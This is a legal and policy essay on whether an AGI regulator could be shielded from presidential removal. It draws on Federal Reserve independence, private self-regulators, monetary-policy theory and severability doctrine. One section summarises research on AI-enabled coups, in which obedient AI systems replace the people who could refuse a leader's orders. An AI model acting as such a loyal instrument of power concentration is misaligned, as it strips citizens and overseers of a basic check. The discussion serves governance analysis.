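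AI testing involves more judgment than that. Someone has to decide which dangers to look for, how hard to attack a model's safeguards and what result counts as a failure. The institutes could probably still run tests and recommend standards if the public board made the final decision and had enough expertise to disagree with them. If the board approved every recommendation because it could not judge the tests, a challenger could argue that the institutes were really in charge.

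The horse racing cases show where the limits may lie. In 2020 Congress asked a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC oversaw it but at first could not reject a rule merely because it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules, and three appeals courts have accepted the new system for writing rules.

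The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The racing authority could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down these powers. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but the judges thought that was too late, because by then the searches and charges had happened and the penalty might already be in force. They compared the system to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop drivers and issue speeding tickets, and reasoned that everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law even if the police later reviewed the fines.

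The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could control enforcement through later review and its own rules. In May, Oklahoma and other states petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn that ruling, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). FBT Gibbons reports that the Fifth Circuit has put its own decision on hold. The Supreme Court does not appear to have resolved the disagreement yet.

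FINRA's position is somewhat stronger. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement from FINRA, remove its board members for cause or withdraw its role. The Fifth Circuit relied on these differences but expressed no view on whether FINRA is constitutional. It also noted that the older decisions in FINRA's favour did not consider a challenge to private enforcement power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, so a later review might have come too late.

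Congress should therefore assume that an AI institute would need the public board's approval before it demanded a developer's data, fined the developer or blocked a model. If the institute found that a model was helping people make a biological weapon, it could warn the board but probably could not order a shutdown on its own. The board would have to be ready to act within hours in such an emergency.

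Several writers would keep the private role small on policy grounds. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow part in overseeing AI. The Cato Institute (2026) discusses an arrangement in which private experts would evaluate models, but a federal agency would have the final word on any decision that could stop a release. It warns that this division may not last, because the securities exchanges also began with considerable freedom to govern themselves.

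The need for public supervision also defeats the main purpose of copying the Fed, which is independence from the President. The public board must control the private institutes more firmly as they do more. But a board that approves investigations and decides which models companies may release clearly exercises executive power, so under *Slaughter* the President must be able to dismiss its members. The President could then control the institutes through the board. The President could likewise control a FINRA-style regulator through the SEC, whose commissioners the President can now probably remove at will.

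### Conflicts of interest and appointments

Private ownership raises a second objection, because companies would help regulate their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set working hours and wages for others. The horse racing law survived a similar challenge because it bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the racing authority's board. Congress could write the same rule for AI institutes, but developers' ownership would then be only formal, since they could elect outsiders to the board but not their own employees. Without such a rule, the conflict of interest would be worse than in horse racing, since a few developers make most of the leading models and each has a strong interest in delaying the others.

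Congress would also have to decide who chooses the institutes' directors. The constitutional rules for appointing federal officers bind a corporation only if it is part of the government. Under *Lebron*, the Amtrak case, that depends mainly on who created the corporation and who chooses its directors.

The Fifth Circuit held that the racing authority is private under that test. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law, and it selects its own directors. The AI institutes would be less clearly private because Congress would create them. If developers chose most of the directors, the institutes would probably still count as private, and the limits on delegation would apply. If the public board chose most of them, the institutes would probably be part of the government, and any directors with significant power would need valid appointments.

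Some lawyers would apply the appointment rules more widely. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view in 2007. The Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could adopt that approach in place of *Lebron*. If it did, developers could not elect directors who enforced AI rules, however closely the public board supervised them.

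The joint committee would be the most vulnerable part of the design. Its five institute presidents would owe their positions to directors elected by private companies. If the seven public members split four to three on whether to license a model, the institute presidents would decide the outcome. The Fed's committee, the FOMC, can split the same way, and members of Congress have challenged the Reserve Bank presidents' votes on it in court. In *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1986), a trial judge upheld those votes, relying partly on the long history of private participation in central banking. The appeals court affirmed without deciding the constitutional question.

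An AI committee would lack that history and have a different kind of power. The FOMC mostly decides what the Fed itself will buy and sell. The public Board of Governors makes the rules that bind private banks, and the Reserve Banks examine those banks under the Board's authority. A committee that licensed models would give private representatives a power that their counterparts at the Fed lack. A closer copy would let the joint committee manage the institutes' own computers and leave licensing to the public board, whose members the President could dismiss.

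### Which AI tasks could the Fed take on?

If Congress gave the work to the Fed, it would not have to find a forerunner for a new agency, because the Fed's governors already have an exception to the president's removal power. But a footnote in *Cook* withheld approval from new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. A new AI task is therefore legally safest if the Fed already has the power to do it, or if it is close to monetary policy.

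The Fed would not need new powers to study how AI affects the economy or to use AI systems in its forecasts. Federal law requires it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and it cannot do that well without knowing whether AI is replacing workers or making goods cheaper.

Supervising how banks use AI would be nearly as safe, because the Fed already supervises banks. In 2011 the Fed issued guidance on the risks of relying on quantitative models, which can include AI. The Bank Service Company Act also lets bank regulators examine some outside companies that perform services for banks. The Fed might therefore be able to inspect an AI system that a developer runs for a bank's lending department, but it could not use that authority to inspect the rest of the developer's work.

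Control over credit for data centres is harder to classify. The Fed already affects the cost of building them when it changes interest rates. Congress could also let the Fed limit bank loans for data centres or require banks to hold more capital against those loans. The Credit Control Act of 1969 is a partial precedent. It let the Fed restrict particular kinds of credit, but only if the President authorised it to, as President Carter did in 1980. The Act is therefore not an example of the Fed using such a power independently.

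The reason for the limits would probably matter. A rule against heavy borrowing for data centres would be close to monetary policy if the borrowing was pushing up prices or endangering banks, but much further from it if Congress wanted to slow down AI development. A developer would search the statute and the Fed's records for evidence that the purpose was to slow AI.

Lending to data centres might have a better historical basis than restricting loans to them. The footnote mentions only "regulatory powers", and the First Bank made ordinary commercial loans, so the Fed could argue that lending is closer to its predecessors' work than imposing fines is. But if the Fed chose which AI companies received public credit, it would invite the charge of favouritism that Andrew Jackson made against the Second Bank.

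Licensing frontier models is the task that most needs an independent regulator, and it is the furthest from monetary policy. Supporters of giving it to the Fed could argue that AGI might cause mass unemployment or a collapse in prices, and that a dangerous model could be used to attack the banking system. Those effects would matter to the Fed, but so do oil shortages, wars and epidemics. If affecting prices and jobs were enough, Congress could let the Fed license power stations and vaccines. The footnote seems designed to prevent that.

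### Could the assignment endanger the governors?

If Congress gave the Fed the power to license AI models anyway, the footnote suggests that a court should strike down the new power and leave the governors' protection from removal in place. It questions whether Congress "could assign" such powers, but does not say that the governors would lose their protection if Congress tried. A court would also have a practical reason to do this, since the five justices in the majority wanted to avoid doubt about who controls interest rates.

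But the governors' protection from removal would not be completely safe. Bamzai and Nielson warned that the governors could lose it because of the Fed's regulatory work. *Cook* answered that warning only for the Fed's existing powers, so an opponent could argue that a new power over AGI changes the answer.

An AI licensing system would also give powerful companies a reason to make that argument. A developer that lost a licence worth billions of dollars could claim that the officials who made the decision were unconstitutionally protected from removal, much as the law firm Seila Law did when the CFPB investigated it. A future administration might support the developer, and would not have to contradict itself much, because the Government's concession in *Cook* was about the tradition of independent monetary policy. The justices would then consider the Fed's protection, which only five of them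 voted for in 2026, in a case about AI, where the historical argument is weakest.

The new duties could make individual governors easier to dismiss even if the protection survived, because under *Cook*, "cause" depends partly on a governor's duties. Once governors licensed AI models, a President could accuse one of ignoring a dangerous test result or hiding shares in a developer. A true charge might be a good reason for removal. Removing the governor would also open a seat on the committee that sets interest rates, so a dispute about AI safety could change monetary policy.

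Giving the Fed the AGI job might not keep the White House out of AI decisions. A President would probably demand to review the Fed's AI licensing rules before publication, as Executive Order 14215 requires for its bank regulations. The governors might then lose much of their freedom to write those rules, even if they kept their jobs.

Congress could reduce the danger by stating that the AI powers end, or pass to a Cabinet secretary, if a court finds them incompatible with the governors' protection. It could also put a separate AI bureau inside the Fed and give the governors no part in its decisions. Congress used that design for the CFPB in 2010, placing it within the Federal Reserve System under its own director. This kept the Fed's governors out of consumer protection cases, but the Supreme Court still struck down the director's job protection in *Seila Law*.

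## Do the reasons for central bank independence apply to AGI?

On the broadest reading of the Federal Reserve exception, some government work needs protection from politicians. An AGI authority that relied on this reading would have to explain why a President should not control interest rates and show that the same reason applies to AGI. Judges have mostly stated the reason in loose terms. In the Supreme Court's *Cook* opinion, Roberts wrote that a government "often may favor ephemeral short-term gains over long-term growth". Economists have a more precise argument that holds even when politicians are not short-sighted.

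### The time inconsistency problem

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it and, later, good reason to abandon it. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But once houses exist there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build. The government ends up with houses in the wrong place and a bill for defences, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

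Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Employers and workers agree wages partly on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A surprise therefore brings a temporary gain in jobs and output. A simple version of the model gives society's loss as:

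loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. The number a measures how much society dislikes inflation, and b measures how much it gains from each percentage point of surprise inflation. A government that takes expectations as given will raise inflation until the harm from a little more, aπ, equals the benefit, b, so it chooses π = b/a whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect b/a, the surprise disappears, and society is left with a loss of b²/(2a).

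With a = 1 and b = 4, there are three possible outcomes:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation, and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People believe the promise, and the government breaks it | 0% | 4% | −8 (a gain) |
| People expect the government to do what suits it at the time | 4% | 4% | 8 |

The government would prefer the second row, but because everyone knows that, it ends up in the third. Employment is no higher than in the first row, but inflation is 4%. A promise of low inflation does not help on its own, because people have no reason to believe it. Barro and Gordon thought that fear of losing its reputation might restrain a government, though usually not enough to reduce inflation to zero.

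In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed instead giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the central banker's own a is 4, the banker chooses inflation of 1%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. Rogoff did not recommend a banker who cared only about inflation, because that banker would let too many people lose their jobs after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

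In this model, protection from dismissal helps only because it stops the government from overruling or replacing a banker with stricter views. A protected banker who shared the public's preferences would still choose 4%.

Some central bankers doubt that the model describes them. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair in the mid-1990s, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had never felt tempted to surprise the public and did not think his colleagues had. If he is right, the better reason for independence is that politicians want a boom before an election, a problem William Nordhaus had modelled in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975).

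### Does independence work?

The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by combining two existing indices. Germany and Switzerland had the top score and average inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain had the lowest scores and average inflation of about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. This fits the model, in which a credible commitment to low inflation does not reduce output.

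A comparison of sixteen countries cannot show whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a financial sector strong enough to resist inflation will produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared 62 countries and found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. This last result is the most relevant to dismissal, and it suggests that how governments treat central bankers can matter more than the legal protections they have.

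More recent work follows a single central bank over time. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses Presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016, which record more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts between Presidents and Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of these contacts and Clinton had 6. Because a President may contact the Fed for advice during a recession rather than to apply pressure, Drechsel built his estimate around late 1971, when Nixon wanted easier money before the 1972 election.

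The evidence of pressure in that period is strong. When Arthur Burns became Fed Chair, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would "independently" reach Nixon's own views. In February 1972 Nixon told an adviser that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come round. Burns wrote in his diary of a "stern letter" demanding a larger money supply. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee favoured tighter policy than Burns proposed, while afterwards 12 of 17 favoured easier policy.

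Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the price increase at more than 8%. He found little sign of any benefit to output or employment, so a President who pressures the Fed may not get the boom he wants. One likely reason is that people notice the pressure and expect more inflation.

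Drechsel defines a shock from political pressure partly by a rise in prices, and so assumes the direction of the effect and estimates only its size and persistence. The estimate also relies heavily on one President's pressure on the Fed, although adding Lyndon Johnson's gave similar results. Some historians think Burns eased policy because he blamed inflation on trade unions, not because he gave in to pressure.

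Burns already had for-cause protection, so Nixon could not lawfully have fired him from the Board over interest rates, yet Burns apparently yielded to political pressure anyway. Drechsel's work is good evidence that such pressure does harm, but it does not measure how much of that harm the removal clause prevents.

### What would the AGI equivalent be?

An AGI regulator could face a time inconsistency problem. Suppose the government gains 5 units of benefit from the release of any new model, but an unsafe model also carries an expected harm of 3. Developers can make their models safe at some cost to themselves, and will do so only if they expect the government to block unsafe ones. The government announces that it will block them, but once a developer has finished an unsafe model, releasing it is worth 2 to the government and blocking it is worth nothing, so the government allows the release.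 Developers foresee this and skip the safety work. If the government could make a believable commitment to block unsafe models, the country would have safe models worth 5 each.

A Rogoff-style regulator, one that feared accidents more than the public did, would solve this problem. If it valued the harm at 6 instead of 3, it would block the unsafe model, and developers would know that.

But the time-inconsistency argument weakens as the expected harm grows. If the harm were 20, any government that counted it honestly would block the model, and developers would expect it to. The argument is therefore better for insulating decisions about moderate risks than decisions about catastrophic risks, which are the main reason people want an AGI authority. For catastrophic risks, the case for independence has to be that politicians will miscount the harm.

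The reasons for central bank independence might apply to AGI. A President could press a testing body to clear a system in October in order to announce a medical breakthrough or a lead over China before the November vote. Any failure would appear months later. Nixon made the same calculation about monetary policy. A President could ignore even a large harm if it would come late enough or seemed unlikely enough.

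Political pressure could also make AGI decisions too strict. A President might block a safe system because voters feared for their jobs, or because its developer had supported an opponent. In monetary policy, politicians are usually tempted to push for lower rates, so Rogoff could say what kind of person to appoint. Nobody can say in advance whether politics will make AGI decisions too permissive or too strict. A cautious regulator would correct the first error but worsen the second, for instance by delaying a system that could speed up drug discovery.

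International competition weakens the comparison further. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can gain speed by neglecting safety, and the danger can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. The Fed can keep American inflation low whatever another country's central bank does, but an independent American AI regulator could bind only American developers, not their foreign rivals. If those rivals then moved ahead, the regulator's commitment might not reduce the danger much.

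This is one reason Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman looked to international finance in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They proposed a "technoprudential" approach, modeled on the bodies that monitor risks to the global financial system. Suleyman runs AI businesses, so he has an interest in how AI is regulated. Their model also borrows more from the supervision of financial stability than from the setting of interest rates, but *Cook* tied the Fed's constitutional protection to monetary policy.

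### How close is the comparison?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested when a legislature should insulate an agency from politics in *Unelected Power* (2018). Roughly, it should be able to set a clear goal that society has settled on, and politicians should be unable to commit to that goal themselves. The agency should not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Monetary policy passes this test fairly well. Most AGI decisions do not:

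| | Monetary policy | AGI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | 2% inflation, with monthly data | No agreed measure of acceptable risk |
| Instruments | Mainly one interest rate | Licences, security rules, limits on training, access and use |
| Coercive reach | Works mostly through markets | Orders to particular companies, or direct use of powerful systems |
| Reversibility | The committee can change course within weeks, though inflation may persist | A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights |
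| Agreement on goals | Broad | Limited |

The most serious difference may be that an AGI regulator would lack a target. When American consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, anyone could see that the Fed had missed its goal. An AGI regulator's failures might stay invisible until a disaster. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the country would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. At 5% a year, the chance would still be about 60%. After a decade without a catastrophe, voters would therefore have little evidence of whether the regulator was competent or lucky. Test scores would help only with the dangers that somebody had thought to test for.

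An AGI regulator would also have more tools than the Fed, which would make favouritism easier to hide. An official with one main tool and one published target has little room to disguise a favour. An AGI regulator could relax a security rule for one company, delay another's licence and limit a third's computing power, and defend each choice on technical grounds. A change in interest rates helps some people more than others, but the Fed cannot easily aim it at one company. An authority that ran AGI itself would have even more power, because it could use the systems for surveillance or cyberattacks without having to order a private company to act.

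Some AGI decisions cannot be reversed, which is a reason both for and against independence. If a President forces the release of a model's weights before an election, the next President cannot undo it. That is a strong reason to keep Presidents from making the decision. But a protected board could make the same mistake, and it would be just as permanent. Voters can respond to a bad interest rate decision by electing people who will appoint different governors, and the economy will usually recover. They may have no remedy if an unelected board makes an irreversible decision.

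The Fed's goal of low inflation has unusually broad support. In the Barro–Gordon model, keeping inflation low requires no long-run sacrifice, so the public gives up nothing by delegating the choice. In practice, fighting inflation can put millions of people out of work for a time, and they are seldom the ones who gain most from stable prices. Still, almost nobody campaigns for 10% inflation. People disagree much more deeply about how fast AI should advance, how much risk is worth taking for new medicines, and who should own the gains. These are political choices, even when the answers are described as technical.

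Blinder extended the argument beyond monetary policy in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), suggesting that an independent body could design the details of the tax code after elected politicians had set its broad goals. The same division could work for parts of AI policy. Congress could decide that no company may release a model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and independent scientists could decide whether a particular model crosses that line. Their question would be narrow, and other experts could check the answer. Whether to build a superintelligence and which country should have access to it are not technical questions of this kind. The economic case for independence therefore supports independent measurement of AGI much more than independent control.

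### Whom should voters blame?

The Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* objected to independence on democratic grounds, which apply even where independence would produce better decisions. Roberts wrote in the opinion that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He relied on Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Charles Pinckney, another delegate to the Constitutional Convention, predicted that an able council would thwart a President and that a weak one would shield him from blame.

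The objection is serious for AGI. If a protected board approved a model that later caused a disaster, the President could truthfully say that it was not his decision. Voters could not remove the board, and with 14-year terms some members might outlast three Presidents.

Thomas took the argument further in his *Cook* dissent, writing that the framers chose "government by the people" whether or not unaccountable officials would run the economy better. He and Gorsuch both traced the case for insulated experts to Woodrow Wilson, who had called the people "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn" and foolish. People can support independence without sharing Wilson's contempt, since voters can reasonably want to bind themselves in advance, as they do through a constitution. But it is harder to claim that voters have consented when they have never agreed on what the experts should pursue.

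Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the Government to take charge of developing superintelligence and thought this better than leaving it to the heads of private companies. He argued that courts, elections and the separation of powers have long restrained the Government.

Elections are a blunt check, however. A voter has one vote to judge a President on AI, taxes, wars and everything else, and a President in a second term cannot run again. Hamilton's argument also assumed that the public could discover misconduct "with facility" and "clearness", which would be difficult if the Government ran its AGI project in secret.

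### The danger of presidential control

Gorsuch joined the *Slaughter* majority, but his concurrence contains the beginning of a stronger reply. Electoral accountability is a good thing, he wrote, but it "cannot be the only thing". He worried that a President who controlled every agency could use their powers together. A company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, but perhaps not a hostile new rule from a second and a prosecution arising from a third as well. Sotomayor also warned in dissent that a President could turn agencies against enemies and use them to reward allies. AGI could make both easier, because systems that read documents and draft charges could pursue many more targets at once than human staff.

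Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most direct version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed other people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems that could replace those people would remove that check, especially if the systems were loyal to one person. Aschenbrenner counted generals who refuse illegal orders among the existing restraints on government. If *AI-Enabled Coups* is right, AGI weakens this restraint he relied on.

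Their argument also exposes a weakness in the theory behind *Slaughter*. Madison's "chain of dependence" ran through people, who could refuse orders. Jackson had to publicly dismiss his Treasury Secretary before he could move the Government's deposits out of the Second Bank. With an AI system that simply obeyed, he would not have had to dismiss anyone.

This is a good reason not to give one President sole control of AGI, but a weaker reason to give control to a protected board. If five commissioners directed the systems, three of them could misuse the same power, and nobody would have elected them. Davidson and his co-authors worry about any small group with exclusive access, including the leaders of AI companies. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier fear that AGI could make the state either too powerful for its citizens to restrain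 or too weak to govern.

The concern about concentrated power is therefore a reason to divide control of AGI, and Congress can do some of this without protecting officials from removal. It could ban certain uses, require a judge's approval before the Government used AGI to investigate Americans, and give its own auditors access to the systems' records. Federal judges have life tenure under the Constitution, so their independence from the President does not depend on the Federal Reserve exception.

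Gorsuch proposed a similar remedy. He wanted Congress to take back the power to make law and the courts to take back the power to decide cases, rather than to restore commissioners' protection from removal. He also noted that Congress can give a power away by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the President vetoes the attempt. This is a strong argument for writing the limits on AGI into the first statute, before any President has the systems and a reason to keep them.

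## What happens to an AGI authority if its protection is struck down?

Suppose Congress gives an AGI authority broad powers because it expects the members to be protected from dismissal, and a court then strikes down that protection. The authority would probably survive with all its powers, and the President could fire its members at will. Congress would have given the President the control over AGI that it meant to withhold.

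### Why courts keep the agency

Severability is the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part. The Supreme Court explained the test in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), a case about a law that required airlines to hire workers who had lost their jobs after deregulation. The law also let either house of Congress veto the regulations that carried it out, a power that was unconstitutional under *Chadha*. The Court removed that veto and kept the duty to hire.

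Under this test, the rest of the statute survives if it can work on its own, unless it is "evident" that Congress would not have passed it without the invalid part. Doubt about what Congress wanted therefore favours keeping the agency.

The Supreme Court applied the severability test to removal protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). It struck out the limits on dismissing the audit board's members and let the board carry on as before, even though the statute had no severability clause, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals* pointed out. Roberts acknowledged that the Court could in theory have removed the board's enforcement powers instead and left "a purely recommendatory panel", but he thought that kind of rewriting was a job for Congress.

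The CFPB's statute did have a severability clause. In *Seila Law*, Roberts also found no sign that Congress would have preferred no CFPB to one supervised by the President, SCOTUSblog reported. Seven justices agreed to keep the agency. Thomas and Gorsuch would have refused to enforce the CFPB's demand for information from the law firm without deciding whether the rest of the statute could survive, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That CFPB's Structure Is Unconstitutional*.

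Footnote 3 of the Supreme Court's opinion in *Slaughter* discusses severability, although the issue was not before the justices. Sotomayor had quoted a 1941 study which found that nobody had proposed an FTC without independence. Roberts replied that such evidence could matter only to severability, and that the Court usually removes the invalid clause and keeps the rest. He left the dissenters free to argue in a later case that Congress would have preferred no agency.

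Sotomayor suggested the opposite remedy, striking down any excessive powers the FTC had gained over the years and keeping its members' protection from removal. The Court did something similar in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), where it fixed a fault in some officials' appointments by changing their powers. Sotomayor's remedy would not help a new AGI regulator much, because its powers would be executive from the start.

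*Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power*, an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises the Court's approach. Courts presume that Congress wants to save as much of a regulatory scheme as possible, so their repairs keep adding to the President's power, and the veto makes it hard for Congress to take that power back. The criticism is fair, but it would be a weak argument for an AGI authority created now. Unlike the Congress of 1914, which could not have foreseen *Slaughter*, Congress now knows that the protection may fail and that courts usually keep the agency. If Congress gives no instructions for that case, a court can reasonably conclude that it accepted the result.

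### What the President would inherit

Most of the authority's other safeguards would remain in the statute but lose much of their force. A seven-year term would become a maximum. A rule reserving some seats for the other party would not stop a President from firing the members who hold them and leaving the seats empty. By the time the Court decided *Slaughter*, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

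Independent funding could make matters worse. It is meant to stop politicians from underfunding the authority, but once the President controlled the members, it would mainly stop Congress from using yearly appropriations to restrain him. The CFPB has had both independent funding and a director the President can remove at will since 2020.

Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but wrote separately about the agency powers the President gains from it. James Landis, a leading defender of expert agencies in the 1930s, had recognised that giving legislative and judicial powers to officials the President could fire risked "merely increasing" the President's own power. *Humphrey's Executor* seemed to remove that risk, and Congress then gave independent agencies broad authority to write rules and judge disputes. The agencies still have those powers after *Slaughter*, but their leaders now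 answer to the President. Gorsuch noted that this puts the agencies' in-house judging under the White House.

An AGI regulator could raise a severe form of the same problem. If its statute told it to license models whose risks were "acceptable", the President could influence what that word meant, which developers met the standard and how the regulator decided their appeals. He might also gain influence over the regulator's scientists. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that makes it easier to dismiss people in "tens of thousands" more government positions, including some in independent agencies.

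Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power had it known that Presidents would control it, and answered "very possibly not". That is still short of the "evident" intent that would make a court strike down a whole agency. He did not propose abolishing any. He wanted the Court to limit the agencies' powers with doctrines it already has:

- Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress itself must make the laws that govern private conduct, although experts can advise it and fill in details. An "acceptable risk" standard would be an obvious target.
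- Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. A power to halt AI training would need explicit words.
- The vagueness doctrine requires Congress to define what conduct the law punishes.
- The right to a jury and an independent judge limits in-house trials. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to seek civil penalties for fraud. Large fines on AI developers might need one too.

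No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, and he admitted that the Court has sometimes "shrunk from" applying the nondelegation doctrine. His remedies would weaken the regulator as well as the President, since a developer could use them to challenge a sensible safety rule. They would also do little to restrain a President who directed the Government's own AGI systems, because running those systems need not involve making rules for private parties or deciding their cases.

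### How a challenge would arise

A challenge could begin with the President firing a member without giving a valid cause. The member would sue, and the Government would argue that the protection was unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies have sued over dismissals since January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some, like Cook, kept their jobs during the lawsuit, but Slaughter was out of office for most of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final ruling. An AGI authority could approve several generations of models in that time.

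A company under investigation could also bring the challenge. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, sued after the audit board criticised its work and opened a formal investigation. The Court let the firm sue without waiting for a penalty. But the firm won only a declaration that any board enforcing the rules against it must be constitutional, and the Court refused to stop the board's work.

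Undoing an agency's past actions is harder. In *Collins*, shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to reverse an agreement that sent the companies' profits to the Treasury. As Nielson (2021) explains, an invalid removal clause does not automatically void an agency's actions, and a challenger who wants relief for past harm must show that the clause made a difference. The Court gave examples of evidence that might be enough: a judge blocked the President's attempt to fire the director, or the President said publicly that he would fire the director if the law allowed it.

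Few companies will have evidence like that. Nachmany finds that lower courts have set the burden of proving harm "quite high". Gamboa (2025), in *Illegitimacy Here and Now*, argues that some courts have made it almost impossible to meet. He thinks this conflicts with *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), which let companies challenge an agency's structure in court before the agency's proceedings against them had ended. *Axon* can be partly reconciled with *Collins*, because it concerned when a company may sue rather than what the company can win, which was the issue in *Collins*.

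A developer that lost a licence would therefore find it easier to show that the members' protection was invalid than to get the licence back. Seila Law won in the Supreme Court in 2020, but an appeals court later enforced the CFPB's demand because a director whom the President could remove had approved it. The Notice & Comment blog describes a newer case in which a company is trying to stop the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission from investigating its energy trading. The judge paused the company's claim about the commissioners' protection until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. Now that the President can probably fire the commissioners, the investigation could continue under them.

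Some developers might sue even if they had no hope of escaping an order, because winning would give a President they liked control over the regulator. The Justice Department might take their side. In *Seila Law*, it agreed with the law firm that the director's removal protection was unconstitutional, so the Court had to appoint an outside lawyer to defend it.

### Ending or shrinking the powers

Congress could state that the authority's powers end if its members lose their protection from removal. The President would then control an authority with very little power. Courts would have good reason to follow such a clause, since severability depends on what Congress wanted, but no court appears to have ruled on one tied to removal protection.

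The clause could let a President who opposed AI regulation abolish the whole system without a vote in Congress, by firing one member and winning the lawsuit. Developers who opposed regulation would also have an incentive to attack the protection. The clause would be even more dangerous for an authority that ran AGI, because its data centres and model weights would remain government property after it was abolished. They would probably pass to another part of the executive branch unless the statute specified who would hold them or required their destruction.

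A better clause would end only the powers to license, fine and operate, and leave testing and reporting in place. *Free Enterprise Fund* supports this choice, because the Court said Congress could turn the audit board into an advisory panel, even though judges should not. The country would still have no enforcer until Congress acted.

Congress would also need to consider when such a clause takes effect. In *Wilcox* and *Slaughter*, the justices let dismissals take effect through interim orders, long before any final ruling. A clause that took effect only after a final judgment could leave the President in charge of the authority for a year or more. Congress could instead suspend the authority's powers as soon as a President dismissed a member without stating a cause, but that would make the authority even easier to shut down.

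### A fallback procedure

The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, the budget law in *Bowsher*, included a fallback in case the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role in deciding spending cuts. Its drafters expected a challenge, and Representative Mike Synar sued within hours of its signing. Under the fallback, section 274(f), a joint committee of Congress would receive the budget estimates instead and have five days to put the cuts into a joint resolution. Both houses would vote on the resolution without amendments, and the cuts would take effect if it passed and the President signed it.

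In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), defenders of a deficit-reduction law asked the Supreme Court to save its automatic spending cuts by striking down Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General. The majority refused because this might have made him subservient to the President. It also doubted that Congress would have passed the law on those terms, since the House had wanted him involved as a protection against the bias of the White House budget office. The majority instead let the law's fallback procedure take effect.

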